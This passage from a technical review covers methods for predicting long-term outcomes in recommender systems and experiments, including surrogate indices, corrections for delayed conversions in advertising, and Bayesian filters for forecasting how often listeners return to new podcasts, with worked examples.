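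Sometimes a team can observe the outcome it cares about during the test, but only with a lot of noise. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives some weight to the proxy and the rest to that outcome. Chou applied this to a Netflix programme whose team cares about plays but can measure effects on clicks about six times more sensitively. Based on 15 past tests, the best blend used only clicks when each group had fewer than about 2 million users. It gave clicks 52% of the weight at 5 million users per group and about 10% at 25 million.

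Relying on the proxy alone becomes riskier as tests get larger. Suppose a change raises clicks but has no effect on plays. A small test may miss the extra clicks, but a large one will almost certainly detect them, so the company will launch a useless change. Blending reduces this risk by shifting weight to the outcome, but this isn't possible when the outcome takes 60 days to measure and the test lasts two weeks.

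Chou also split each experiment to check for correlated noise, and found that the noise made little difference to the slope between clicks and plays. A company could run the same check on its own past experiments before deciding whether to correct for the noise.

### A targeting policy trained on an index

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In August 2018, the newspaper lowered the price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. It chose them at random, but people who seemed likely to cancel had a higher chance of being chosen. The index used what subscribers paid and which sections they read during the first six months to predict three-year revenue.

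The researchers then trained a policy to choose the option with the highest predicted revenue for each subscriber. It would have given the discount to 21% of them. The index predicted a gain of $40 per subscriber over three years compared with giving no discounts, with a 95% confidence interval of $10 to $75. In July 2019, the newspaper ran a second experiment on about 95,000 subscribers, using this policy with some random variation to choose who would get one of six offers. The estimated benefit of the policies from the two experiments was $4–5 million over three years, but this estimate relies on the index's forecasts.

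For a more independent test, Yang and colleagues waited until they had 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment. They trained one policy on that revenue and another on an index that predicted it from the first six months. The index policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, so the comparison depended on the other 28%, and few people had received the discount. Sigerson and colleagues note that the test had low statistical power. It rules out a very large loss from using the index but doesn't show that the two policies were equally good.

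Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on giving no discounts. Short-term revenue is a poor guide here because a discount costs up to $15.52 in the first eight weeks, while the benefit of keeping a subscriber comes later. The index policy beat giving no discounts when it used at least two months of data. After one month, the discounts were still running, so the data couldn't show how subscribers would react when the price went back up.

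A targeting policy can also work despite some errors that would spoil a revenue estimate. If the index predicts a gain of $30 from a discount and the true gain is $10, the decision is the same. Yang and colleagues show that the policy loses money only when the error changes which option looks best for a subscriber.

### When a learner optimizes the index

An index that works well for judging experiments can fail once a system optimizes for it. In the earlier example of notifications sent on day 7, suppose 40% of new users visit that day. They average 30 active days in their first 60, compared with 10 for everyone else, so the index predicts 20 more active days for a user who visits on day 7. If a notification brings back another 10% of users that day, the forecast rises by 2 active days per user. But if those users visit once and then carry on as they would have anyway, the true gain is 0.1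 days per user.

This can happen without anyone trying to game the metric. A bandit that chooses when to send notifications, with the index as its reward, will settle on day 7 because notifications sent then get the highest reward. If the app repeats them every seven days, it can keep producing weekly activity that looks like a habit.

Retraining the index on newer data solves only part of the problem. The day-7 visitors now include 40 regular visitors for every 10 who came because of the notification. The regular visitors have 30 active days and the notification-driven visitors have 11, for an average of 26.2. The new index therefore still adds about 16 active days for a notification-driven visit that brings only one, and the platform has to wait 60 days for even this partial correction.

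As in the earlier clickbait example, the risk grows with the number of options, because a learner is more likely to find one whose forecast is much too high. *The Boston Globe*'s policy chose from at most seven options for each subscriber, so its results are limited evidence about a recommender choosing from thousands of items.

### The short-run outcome as an alternative

Many practitioners doubt that an elaborate index is worth the effort. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that a short-run version of the outcome itself, such as active days over two weeks instead of two months, is often hard to beat. Netflix's comparison of 200 tests supports this view, since its forecasts used only the first 14 days of the outcome.

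A simple measure is also easier to explain. When an index moves, managers want to know why, and participants said people stop trusting an index if no one can explain the change. This conflicts with Lal and colleagues' advice to combine many noisy signals, which can improve a forecast but makes it harder to trace. Participants also thought it reasonable to use judgment to adjust a forecast when a test clearly differs from past tests.

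Participants named some exceptions. The share of users who are active at least once a month has no obvious two-week version, and travel bookings are too infrequent for a short test to measure well. Short-run revenue can be misleading when raising it reduces engagement. They also thought that short-run outcomes could fail to predict long-run ones for new products and radical redesigns.

In the job-training trial, employment over the first six quarters overstated the long-term effect by 83% but had the right sign. This does not necessarily contradict the practitioners, because workshop participants mostly judged a proxy by whether it led to the right decision.

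An index may help more when a recommender has to rank items. In the earlier example of three podcasts, show A brought more listening days than show C in the first week, but C brought twice as many over 60 days. An index trained on older shows could learn that listeners who average 2.6 active days in the first week go on to reach 8, while those who average 1.8 reach only 2. It would then rank C first after a week. This depends on the new shows' listeners forming habits as earlier listeners did, which the platform can't confirm until more of the 60 days have passed.

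## Correcting for outcomes that have not arrived

A surrogate index replaces the long-term outcome with a forecast. When the outcome is a single event at an unknown time, such as taking out a subscription, a platform can instead keep that event, the conversion, as the target and correct for the cases where it hasn't happened yet. Engineers call learning from these incomplete outcomes the *delayed feedback* problem. Advertising companies have done most of the work on it, because advertisers often pay only if a user takes a specific action, such as buying a product.

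### Why "not yet" is not "no"

Suppose 10% of the people who see an offer eventually subscribe, after delays that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 20 days. The share of eventual subscriptions that arrive within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), which is 29.5% at day 7, so only 2.95% of the people who saw the offer have subscribed by then. A model trained on that day's data, with everyone else labeled "no", will learn a rate less than a third of the true one.

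Of every 10,000 people who saw the offer a week ago, 295 have subscribed, 705 will subscribe later and 9,000 never will. Someone who hasn't subscribed yet has a 705 in 9,705 chance of doing so, or 7.3%. By day 60 this falls to about 0.5%, so anyone who hasn't subscribed by then is very unlikely to. Statisticians call an outcome *censored* if too little time has passed to observe all of it.

The undercount would be equal for all items and leave their order unchanged if they had the same age and delays, but a catalogue mixes old and new items. Suppose two offers both have an eventual subscription rate of 10%. The platform has shown the first at a steady rate for a year, so about 95% of its subscriptions have arrived and its raw rate is 9.5%. It launched the second a week ago, and most viewers saw it in the last few days, so only about 16% of its subscriptions have arrived and its raw rate is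 1.6%. The new offer's raw rate is about a sixth of the old one's solely because of its age, and a recommender trained on these labels will show it less.

### Chapelle's two models

Most later work builds on *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (Chapelle, 2014), which dealt with conversions that could come up to a month after someone saw an ad. The paper fits two models together, one for whether a user will ever convert and one for how long a converting user takes. If *x* is what the system knows about the user and the item, the first model gives the probability *p*(*x*) of an eventual conversion. The second gives a daily rate λ(*x*), so the average delay is 1/λ(*x*) days.

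The *likelihood* is the probability that the models assign to what the log shows. For a user who converted after *d* days, it is the chance of converting at all times the probability density of that delay:

Converted: *p*(*x*) × λ(*x*) × e^(−λ(*x*)*d*)

A user who hasn't converted after *t* days either never will or will do so later, so the likelihood adds the two possibilities:

Not yet converted: 1 − *p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) × e^(−λ(*x*)*t*)

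In the example, λ is 0.05 and the second expression is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.705 = 0.970 at day 7. After one day it is 0.995, and it would be close to 1 for any plausible conversion rate, so a very recent user has almost no influence on the fit. After many months it approaches 1 − *p*(*x*), the likelihood of an ordinary negative label. Training chooses the parameters that maximize the product of these terms over all users.

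One way to do this is to alternate between guessing and fitting, as *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) does. The algorithm uses the current parameters to calculate each unconverted user's chance of converting later. It then refits both models, counting a user with a 7.3% chance as 7.3% of a "yes" and 92.7% of a "no". In the example, the 9,705 unconverted users count as 705 conversions. Adding the 295 observed conversions gives 1,000 out of 10,000, which is the true rate.

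The method can only recover the true rate if it has learned the delays correctly, and recent data are a poor source for that. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, point out that labels from a short window can't distinguish a low conversion rate from slow conversions. These three invented items all have a raw rate of 2.95% at day 7:

| Eventual rate | Average delay | Share of the first week's conversions that came in its first half |
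|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 2 days | 85% |
| 10.0% | 20 days | 54% |
| 18.4% | 40 days | 52% |

The exact conversion times separate the first item from the others, but telling the second from the third would take several thousand conversions, and therefore more than 100,000 users. In practice, the delay model has to learn from older data, which for a new item means data on other items.

### Waiting for the labels

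The simplest alternative is to wait a fixed time before labelling each example. With an average delay of 20 days, a 7-day window misses 70% of conversions. A 60-day window misses only 5%, but the newest training example is then two months old.

The harm from a stale model depends on how fast the system's inputs change. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reported that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the ad model could do serious damage. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that predicted how much shoppers on Alibaba's Taobao would spend after clicking an ad. The first was trained on complete labels after a seven-day wait, and the second on each purchase as it came in, with no correction for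 purchases still to come. The second ranked clicks more accurately, with an AUC of 0.8165 against 0.8055, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The first model also updated only once a day, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seven-day wait.

Learning from partial labels still made the predicted amounts too low. After Taobao clicks that led to a purchase, shoppers spent about 40% of the eventual total immediately and just over 60% within a day.

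### Weighting fresh labels

*Importance weighting* gives fresh labels the same kind of weights that off-policy estimation uses. A subscription that has arrived by day 7 counts as 1/0.295, or about 3.4 subscriptions. A person who hasn't subscribed by then counts as 0.927 of a "no", the chance that they never will. In the example, the 295 subscriptions count as 1,000 and the 9,705 others as 9,000.

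Weighting removes the bias but leaves the estimate noisy. With 1,000 users, the weighted estimate at day 7 has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, nearly twice what it would be with complete outcomes from the same users. After one day, each subscription would have a weight of about 20, so one or two early conversions could make an item look excellent by chance. If nobody can convert before a 30-day free trial ends, the probability of seeing a conversion during the trial is zero, and weighting cannot correct for the missing outcomes.

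Twitter used a different scheme that required no estimate of the delay. Its system recorded every ad impression as a "no" immediately, then added a second copy labelled "yes" if the user clicked. With a true click rate of 10%, 100 impressions eventually produce 100 "no" rows and 10 "yes" rows, so the share of "yes" is 9.1%. Ktena and colleagues tested two corrections for this. One weights the rows during training, and the other trains on them as they are and converts the prediction afterwards:

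True rate = share of "yes" ÷ (1 − share of "yes")

Here that gives 0.091 ÷ 0.909 = 10%. In a one-week live test reported in 2019, the weighted version raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% compared with the same network without a correction. The test did not account for advertisers' budgets, which would presumably limit the gain in normal operation.

The formula corrects for duplicate rows, but not for clicks that haven't arrived yet. If only 2.95 of the 10 expected "yes" rows have arrived, it gives 2.95%, the same as the raw rate. This matters little for ad clicks because most come quickly. (Twitter waited up to nine hours to label its evaluation data.) With steady traffic, late clicks on older impressions also make up for those still missing from recent ones. Neither condition holds for a new item whose outcome takes weeks.

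Chapelle's method included the delay, but in Twitter's offline tests with the same network it achieved only about three-quarters of the best method's improvement. It was also harder to run, because it needed repeated snapshots of data that the system would otherwise discard. *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model* (2022) notes that keeping a long history makes such models inefficient to train in large recommenders, which helps explain why later work turned to weighting.

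In *Counterfactual Reward Modification for Streaming Recommendation with Delayed Feedback*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) added weighting to a bandit that recommends items such as coupons. Users click on a coupon immediately but make the purchase later. After each batch of recommendations, the algorithm reweights the feedback received so far and uses the modified rewards to update the policy for the next batch. They proved that the modified rewards are correct on average, and the bandit outperformed earlier methods on simulated data and on data from Criteo and WeChat.

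This approach suits outcomes that either happen or don't. Zhang and colleagues at Spotify needed to combine more than 50 daily measurements of listening. They point out that the approach doesn't extend easily to many continuous signals, because the probabilities used to compute the weights become much harder to estimate.

### Modelling the delay more flexibly

With an exponential delay, people who will eventually convert do so at a constant rate, however long they have already waited. Yoshikawa and Imai note that real delays often don't follow this pattern, can rise and fall periodically, and differ in shape across ads and users.

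Assuming the wrong shape for the delay distribution can cause a large error even if the average delay is right. Suppose half of all subscribers take 2 days on average and the other half take 38. The overall average is still 20 days, but 57% of subscriptions arrive in the first week. If the true rate is 10%, the observed rate at day 7 is 5.7%. A platform that assumes one exponential distribution divides this by 0.295 and estimates 19%, nearly double the true rate.

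*Survival analysis*, which statisticians developed to study times until death or mechanical failure, offers more flexible models. Its basic quantity is the *hazard*, the chance that the event happens now if it hasn't happened already. Yoshikawa and Imai place overlapping bump-shaped curves along the time axis and learn the height of each from the features of the ad and the user, so the hazard can take almost any shape. Their model predicted conversions better than Chapelle's exponential model on a real dataset.

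Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, divide the waiting period into windows and train a separate output of one neural network to predict the hazard in each. The chance of converting by the end is one minus the chance of getting through every window without converting:

Chance of converting = 1 − (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

In the subscription example, the hazards for windows ending on days 7, 30 and 60 are 2.95%, 4.96% and 1.88%. The formula gives 9.5%, which is below the eventual rate of 10% because a few people subscribe after day 60.

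We can estimate the first hazard from people who saw the offer last week, but the third requires people who saw it at least 60 days ago. Each estimate therefore uses the most recent data available, but the prediction combines the early behaviour of recent viewers with the late behaviour of people who saw the offer two months ago.

In *MTL-MHOL*, a conversion enters the training data as soon as it happens, but a non-conversion enters only when the window closes. This can push the later hazards up. Suppose 200 users have completed a window and 10 of them converted, a hazard of 5%. Another 200 users are halfway through the window, and 5 have converted so far. Counting those 5 without the other 195 gives 15 out of 205, or 7.3%. Leaving out everyone whose window is still open, whether or not they have converted, would avoid the problem.

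Tejera Vicente and colleagues tested the method offline on data from Criteo and from a private company. It matched FSIW, a strong importance-weighting method. The method's relative cross-entropy, which measures how much better its probabilities are than a constant guess, was 21.5% higher than that of a standard model that ignores delays.

### Lengthening the horizon

*Progressive Horizon Learning* (Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Amazon that trains on short-term versions of the target first and moves to longer ones as they arrive, rather than estimating the missing outcomes. It uses one network with an output for each of several horizons, which for 60-day retention might be 1, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. Each output also receives the prediction for the horizon before it. During training, a user contributes to an output only after reaching that horizon, so nobody counts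 as a "no" too early.

The system makes its recommendations using the longest horizon that is ready. A horizon might count as ready once it has 10,000 complete outcomes and its predictions have an AUC above 0.7 on test data.

Yi and colleagues simulated ten items and 5,000 users a day, with 30-day retention as the goal. Their system needed two days of random recommendations before it could start learning, while systems trained only on 30-day retention needed 31. It led all the others by about day 15, before any 30-day results existed. Two bandits trained only on one-day retention also started early, but the systems trained on 30-day retention eventually overtook them.

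In a live test at Amazon, the method raised 30-day retention by 0.68% over a control chosen by business rules, while a bandit trained on a short-term proxy raised it by 0.21%. But the bandit also used a simpler linear model and lacked the new system's pretrained representation of customers, so the changing horizon may account for only part of the difference. In a second test, the method raised 28-day engagement by 4.1% over the control, but random recommendations also raised it by 2.5%.

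Until the longer outcomes arrive, the method has the same weaknesses as a short-term proxy. In the earlier example of three podcasts, it would have ranked the shows in the wrong order during the first week. It also selects one horizon for the whole system, so once the 60-day output is ready, the system applies it even to a show released yesterday, which contributed no data to that output. Unlike Chapelle's model, the method can handle outcomes such as total viewing time, which isn't a single delayed event.

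### When the delay varies

A correction that uses the same delay for every item can still rank items wrongly. Suppose item A has an eventual conversion rate of 10% and an average delay of 20 days, while item B has a rate of 6% and an average delay of 5 days. At day 7, their raw rates are 2.95% and 4.52%. If the platform assumes that half of all conversions have arrived, it doubles both rates and B stays ahead. A seven-day waiting window would also rank B first. A separate delay estimate for each item, or for each type of item, would put A first.

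Kuaishou's TWICE system groups ads by ten fairly stable features, such as the type of conversion and the advertiser's industry, and learns a delay distribution for each group. On the company's advertising data, using one delay distribution for all ads gave an AUC of 0.9135. Grouping by the ten features raised it to 0.9185, and doubling the number of features added only 0.0002. Very narrow groups would contain too few clicks to learn a delay distribution from, so a new ad has to use the same estimate as other ads in its group.

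Changes in traffic can also distort the delays that a platform observes. Suppose half of an advertiser's converting customers take one day to convert and the other half take 15. Ten days ago, its traffic rose from 1,000 clicks a day to 4,000, while its conversion rate stayed at 10%. Today's conversions consist of 200 from yesterday's 4,000 clicks and 50 from the 1,000 clicks of 15 days ago, so 80% of converting customers appear to take one day. If the platform used that figure to correct the raw rate of 5% observed a week after a click, it would divide by 0.8 and estimate an eventual rate of 6.25% instead of 10%.

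To avoid this, TWICE compares each conversion with the number of clicks that could have produced it. In the example, 200 out of 4,000 and 50 out of 1,000 are both 5%, so the two delays are equally common. TWICE also weights each past click by its predicted chance of converting, in case the quality of the traffic has changed as well as the amount.

This correction works only if the delays are stable. If a sale cuts the average delay from 20 days to 10, about 50% of conversions will arrive in the first week instead of 29.5%. A platform still using the old delays will estimate an eventual rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%. If customers instead start taking longer, it will underestimate the rate. The platform can't quickly tell from recent data whether the rate or the delay has changed, for the same reason that the three items in the earlier table were hard to tell apart.

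### Recent results

The strongest recent result from a deployed system is also from TWICE. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou tested it for eight days on 10% of the traffic in the company's Kwai advertising system, then waited until every user in the test had had 30 days to convert. Compared with Kuaishou's existing model, which used an enhanced form of importance weighting, TWICE raised conversions by 2.06% and revenue by 1.86%. The existing model predicted 96.1% as many conversions as occurred, and TWICE predicted 99.0%. Kuaishou then deployed TWICE to all traffic.

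They also compared methods offline on 15.6 million clicks from Criteo's public data and 174 million from Kuaishou. The worst case was a model trained on labels set one hour after each click and never corrected. The best case was a model trained with immediate access to every 30-day outcome, which is impossible in practice. The table shows how much of the AUC gap between these two models each method closed.

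| Method | Criteo | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's model | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Importance weighting (FSIW) | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| Influence functions (IF-DFM) | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| Combining several windows (MISS) | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| TWICE | 81.8% | 72.7% |

*Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method that estimates how a late conversion would have changed the model's parameters and applies that change directly. This avoids retraining but still requires the complete training data.

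The whole difference was only 0.0073 on Criteo and 0.0150 on Kuaishou's data, so even the uncorrected model ranked most clicks in the right order. Delay does more harm to the predicted probabilities by making them too low. This is especially costly in advertising, where the system multiplies the probability by a bid. It would also affect a recommender that adds up weighted predictions, as LinkedIn's does, because slow outcomes would count too little. These averages cover all clicks, so they are weak evidence of how much a correction helps new items.

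Other recent methods showed gains in offline tests. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how long a user will watch a streamer over three days. For viewers whose three days aren't up, a second model estimates the total from the first day or two. Each day, the system copies its main model, trains the copy on these estimates, uses it for one day and discards it. The main model learns only from complete outcomes, so errors in the estimates can't build up.

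On a public dataset from Kuaishou, this reduced the typical prediction error by 11% compared with waiting for complete outcomes. A version that kept the updates from the estimates achieved about nine-tenths of that improvement, so most of the benefit came simply from using recent data. The delay was only three days, so it is unclear how well the method would work over 60 days.

Li and colleagues at Alibaba improved the accuracy of their spending predictions by 2.19% over earlier methods, partly by scaling up the incomplete totals. In their sample of Taobao clicks that led to a purchase, 54% led to more than one. Chapelle's model describes only whether and when a single conversion happens, so it can't represent the later purchases. It is also a poor fit for Spotify's count of listening days, which is always complete after 60 days. The platform already knows that delay but not the final total,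 which it learns a little more about each day.

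## Updating beliefs with a Bayesian filter

The two *Impatient Bandits* papers (McDonald et al.; Zhang et al.) predict a new podcast's 60-day results with a *Bayesian filter*, a rule that updates the posterior each time new data arrives. The filter starts with a forecast based on older shows and revises it daily, using all of the new show's listener activity so far. It also calculates the forecast's uncertainty, which a bandit needs to choose which shows to try.

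### A daily profile for each show

The filter forecasts a show's stickiness, the average number of days on which people return to the show in the 59 days after first trying it. To do this, it estimates the show's profile, which is the share of listeners who return on each of those days. A profile might start at 20% and fall to 4% by the last day. The 59 shares add up to the show's stickiness.

The app records a *trace* for each listener, a list of 59 ones and zeros for the days on which that person did or didn't return. Even if 15% of a show's listeners return on day 3, any one person's entry for that day is either 1 or 0. The model treats the difference as noise:

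z = θ + ε

Here z is one listener's trace, θ is the show's profile and ε is the noise. The model assumes that the profile and the noise follow normal (Gaussian) distributions:

θ ~ N(μ, Σ) and ε ~ N(0, V)

μ is the average profile of older shows. Σ and V are *covariance matrices*, tables with a row and a column for each day. Σ describes how shows differ from one another. Its diagonal entries give the variance of shows' return rates on each day, and its other entries show whether a high rate on one day tends to go with a high rate on another. V likewise describes how listeners to a single show differ from one another.

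Using two matrices separates correlations across users from correlations across shows, which can have the opposite sign. Suppose people who return to a show on day 1 are more likely to return on day 40, but shows with high return rates on day 1 tend to have low return rates on day 40. The entry for these two days would be positive in V and negative in Σ. A high return rate on day 1 would then lower the show's forecast for day 40.

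The reward is a weighted sum of the daily rates:

Reward = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₅₉θ₅₉

Spotify gives every day a weight of 1. A team that cared only about lasting habits could give the first month a weight of 0 without changing the rest of the method. For outcomes that are not a weighted sum of listening days, such as whether a person renews a subscription, McDonald and colleagues suggest choosing the weights by regression on past data. The reward is then a surrogate index and depends on the same assumptions, so even complete traces would give only the index, not the outcome.

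### Updating on part of a trace

Someone who discovered a show a week ago has seven entries in their trace and 52 still to come. The filter compares the seven entries with the forecast and ignores the rest, so it never counts a future day as a day without listening. It then adjusts the forecast for all 59 days:

G = Σ(all, seen) × [Σ(seen, seen) + V(seen, seen)]⁻¹

New μ = μ + G × [z(seen) − μ(seen)]

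New Σ = Σ − G × Σ(seen, all)

"Seen" means the days observed so far. Σ(seen, seen) is the part of the table for only those days, and Σ(all, seen) is the part that relates every day to them. The −1 means a matrix inverse, which works like division. G is the *gain*, which determines how far a surprise on one day moves the forecast for each of the others. The gain is larger if shows differ a lot, if listeners to the same show behave alike, or if the observed days are closely related to the day being forecast.

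The last line reduces the uncertainty. The 2023 paper prints a plus sign there, which would make the uncertainty grow with every observation. The trace z doesn't appear in that line, so the new uncertainty depends on how many listeners the system has observed and for how long, but not on what they did. A team can therefore calculate in advance how precise its forecast will be after observing, say, 500 listeners for ten days.

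With weights of 1, the forecast of stickiness is the sum of the entries in the new μ. Its variance is the sum of all the entries in the new Σ.

### An example with two outcomes

The calculation is easier to follow with two outcomes instead of 59, such as listening in the first and eighth weeks. Suppose we measure both relative to the average older show and scale them so that shows' true values have a variance of 1. Each outcome then has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. Suppose also that the correlation between the two across shows is 0.6. Individual listeners vary far more than shows do, so we give each outcome a noise variance of 100. For now, we assume the noise in the two outcomes is independent.

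Suppose 300 people try a new show and their early average is 1. Averaging over 300 people reduces the noise variance to 100/300, or about 0.33. The gain for the early outcome is 1/1.33 = 0.75, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.75. The gain for the late outcome is 0.6/1.33 = 0.45, so its forecast rises from 0 to 0.45, although nobody has reached the eighth week. The variance of the late outcome falls to 1 − 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.73.

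More listeners would reduce the variance only a little, to 0.65 with 3,000 and to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 with an unlimited number. Early listening doesn't reveal the remaining differences between shows, so the system has to wait to observe them.

Seven weeks later, the late average for the same 300 people arrives. It is 0.2, which is 0.25 below the forecast. The gain is now 0.73/(0.73 + 0.33) = 0.69, so the mean falls to 0.45 − 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.28 and the variance to 0.23.

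| Data on the new show | Mean of the late outcome | Variance of the late outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| Early average of 1 from 300 listeners | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Early average of 1 from unlimited listeners | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Early average of 1 and late average of 0.2 from 300 listeners | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The early result still has some influence on the final estimate. The late average alone would have given a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.25. With more listeners, the early result would matter less and the estimate would approach the late average.

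If the reward were the sum of the two outcomes, its expected value after the early data would be 0.75 + 0.45 = 1.2. The variances of the early and late outcomes are then 0.25 and 0.73, which add up to 0.98. The variance of the sum is higher, at 1.28, because a show whose true early value is above its estimate will probably also exceed its late forecast. A method that tracked each day's uncertainty separately would therefore understate the uncertainty of the total.

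### Adding each day as it arrives

In real data, the noise on different days is correlated. Someone who likes a show more than most listeners do will probably return to it more often than most in both the first week and the eighth week. This complicates daily updates. If the system has already updated on a listener's first seven days, updating again on all eight would count the first seven twice. The system also can't treat the eighth day as independent evidence, because its noise partly repeats the noise from the first seven.

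McDonald and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem by returning to the original prior and processing every trace again. Zhang and colleagues avoid this reprocessing by transforming each trace so that its noise is independent from day to day. They use the *Cholesky decomposition*, which writes V as L × Lᵀ, where L is a matrix with only zeros above its diagonal and Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying a trace by L⁻¹ produces a list of numbers whose noise has a variance of 1 on every day and no correlation between days.

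L⁻¹ also has only zeros above its diagonal, so the eighth number in the new list depends only on the first eight days of the trace. The system can calculate it as soon as the eighth day ends. The transformation removes the part of each day's noise that could be predicted from earlier days.

To see this with two outcomes, suppose the noise in the early and late outcomes has a correlation of 0.5. A listener who is 10 units above the show's average early on will then be 5 units above it later, on average. The transformation therefore uses the late result minus half the early result. The noise in this difference has a variance of 75 and is unrelated to the early noise. (A further division by √75 gives it a variance of 1.)

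In the earlier example, the difference is 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3, and its forecast was 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.075. The result is now further below the forecast, and the final mean for the late outcome is 0.17 instead of 0.28. The lower mean makes sense because the early average of 1 probably came partly from an unusually keen group of listeners. Those listeners should have raised the late average too, but it was still only 0.2.

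The update then needs only two numbers for each show and each day since discovery. If ℓⱼ is row *j* of L⁻¹ written as a column, nⱼ is the number of listeners whose day *j* has arrived since the last update, and sⱼ is the sum of their transformed values for that day:

New Σ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + n₁ℓ₁ℓ₁ᵀ + n₂ℓ₂ℓ₂ᵀ + …

New μ = New Σ × (Σ⁻¹μ + s₁ℓ₁ + s₂ℓ₂ + …)

Once the system has these counts and sums, updating its beliefs about a show with a million listeners takes no more computation than for a show with a hundred. The listeners can also be at different stages, since those who arrived yesterday contribute only to the first terms.

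The method requires V to be invertible, so no day's noise can be exactly predictable from the noise on other days. The day of the first listen is 1 in every trace, so it has no noise and a system should leave it out.

### Learning the prior from older shows

McDonald and colleagues estimate μ, Σ and V from older shows with complete traces. They average each show's traces to get its profile, then set μ to the average of the profiles and Σ to their covariance. They set V to the covariance of listeners' traces within a show, averaged across shows.

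Their Spotify data contained 8.77 million traces. They fitted the prior to 200 shows from September to December 2021 and tested it on another 200 from January to March 2022. Each show had between 2,400 and 295,000 traces, with a median of 5,800. Stickiness varied between shows, with listeners returning on 3.4 days for the median show and on 2.6 to 4.6 days for the middle half.

The fitted Σ had a clear weekly pattern, presumably because many podcasts release episodes weekly. It also implied that, with unlimited listeners, the first eight days of data would account for 50% of the variance in stickiness and the first month for 95%. If stickiness followed a normal distribution with the same middle range, its standard deviation would be about 1.5 days, falling to about 1 day after eight days of data and 0.3 days after a month. These percentages describe the shows used to fit the prior, so forecasts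 for new shows should be somewhat less precise.

The first ten days accounted for just over half of the variation in how often individual listeners returned. This is partly because people listen more in the days after discovering a show, so more of the variation occurs early, and partly because people who return early tend to keep returning.

To test the forecasts, the researchers sampled 2,000 traces from each of the later shows. They gave the filter some of each show's traces and used the rest to measure that show's actual stickiness. They describe the predictions as relatively accurate after ten days, and adding days or listeners reduced the average error further.

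The simple averages are a poor choice for a platform with smaller samples, because each show's measured profile includes noise from its listeners. In the two-outcome example, a show with 5,800 listeners has a noise variance of 100/5,800, or about 0.02, which is negligible next to the true variance of 1. With 100 listeners per show, the noise would make the measured variance twice the true variance. It would also mix correlations between users into Σ, much as correlated measurement error distorts comparisons between experiments.

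*Empirical Bayes* methods correct for this by choosing the μ and Σ that make the measured profiles most probable after allowing for the noise in each. They also give more weight to shows with more listeners. Zhang and colleagues generally recommend this approach but used simple averages in their experiments, which is reasonable for samples as large as Spotify's.

### Removing the fitted prior

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the fitted prior matters by running their bandit with an uninformative one. They set μ to zero for every day and gave the daily rates a variance of 100 and the noise a variance of 1, with no correlation between days in either. In simulations with 200 shows and real Spotify traces, this bandit accumulated about as much regret as one that waited for complete traces. Both did much worse than the bandit with the fitted prior.

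The uninformative prior makes early data almost useless for comparing shows. Without correlations between days, a listener's first week has no effect on the forecast for the other 52 days. Each unseen rate also has a standard deviation of 10, although a rate can't be below 0 or above 1. The total for the 52 unseen days has a standard deviation of 10 × √52, or about 72 days. The gap between a show in the bottom quarter and one in the top quarter is about two days, so the uncertainty about the unseen days is far larger than the differences that the first week reveals.

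The filter therefore depends on data from older shows about how listening develops, and the update rule alone would have achieved very little. But the test changed the mean, the covariance between shows and the noise together, so we can't tell which mattered most. It also compared a good prior with an extremely bad one. A platform is more likely to have a slightly wrong prior, perhaps because it comes from last year's shows or another country, and the test doesn't measure how much that would hurt the filter's performance. Zhang and colleagues also offer no guarantee about when past data will produce an accurate prior.

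### Adjusting the forecast for each listener

The model so far gives each show one profile for all listeners. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version in which the daily rates depend on the listener's features, such as their tastes. Each show has a set of coefficients for each day, and a listener's expected rate on that day is the sum of their features, each multiplied by its coefficient.

Suppose there are two features, a constant 1 and whether the person regularly listens to news. A news podcast's coefficients for day 30 might be 0.04 and 0.08. The expected rate is then 4% + 8% = 12% for regular news listeners and 4% for everyone else.

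The filter updates these coefficients in the same way as before, except that each transformed observation now measures a combination of days and features. Data from people who don't follow the news still improve the forecast for those who do, because both forecasts use the first coefficient. This helps when a new show's first listeners include few people with a particular taste. (The published algorithm for this version also contains a misprint. In the update of μ, the old mean should go with the old Σ⁻¹, as in the formula above, and not with the new one.)

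Personalization makes the prior much harder to fit. With 50 features and 59 days, each show has 2,950 coefficients, and their covariance matrix has about 4.4 million distinct entries. Data from a few hundred older shows isn't enough to estimate that many entries without simplifying assumptions. The simple averages no longer work either, because a show's average trace now depends on who listened to it, so McDonald and colleagues suggest empirical Bayes.

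The model is also linear, so it adds up the effects of different features. If a political satire appeals only to people who like both news and comedy, the designers have to add a feature for that combination. Zhang and colleagues say the update also works with kernel models, which can represent some curved relationships, but that efficient updates for other kinds of model remain an open problem. Spotify used a version with listener features in its live test.

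### Normal distributions and yes-or-no data

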